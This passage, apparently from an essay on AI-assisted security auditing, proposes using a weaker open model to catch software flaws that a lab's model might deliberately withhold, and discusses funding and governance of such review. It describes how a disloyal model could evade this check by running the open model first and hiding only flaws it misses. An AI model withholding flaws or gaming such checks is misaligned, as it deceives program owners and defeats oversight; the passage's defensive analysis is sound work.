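This arrangement lets people use a model without trusting it to judge its own work, but it does not reveal flaws that the model deliberately leaves unreported. A weaker open model could help find them. Suppose the laboratory's model withholds ten flaws in a program, and the open model has an independent 15% chance of finding each one. The open model will then find at least one about 80% of the time, and the program's owners would ask why the stronger model had missed it. A disloyal model could lower the risk of detection by running the open model first and hiding only the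 flaws that the open model misses. The group running the open model should therefore keep its exact tools private and change them from time to time.

The maintainers and the second group also need money and time that many projects don't have. A laboratory could pay for this work, but reviewers who depend on its money might hesitate to criticize it, so a foundation or government would be a better source of funding. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the best long-term home for large security projects. It could also keep the list of unpatched flaws and decide which defenders get the strongest models. For now, Anthropic itself decides which defenders get Mythos, with the US government involved in the most sensitive cases.
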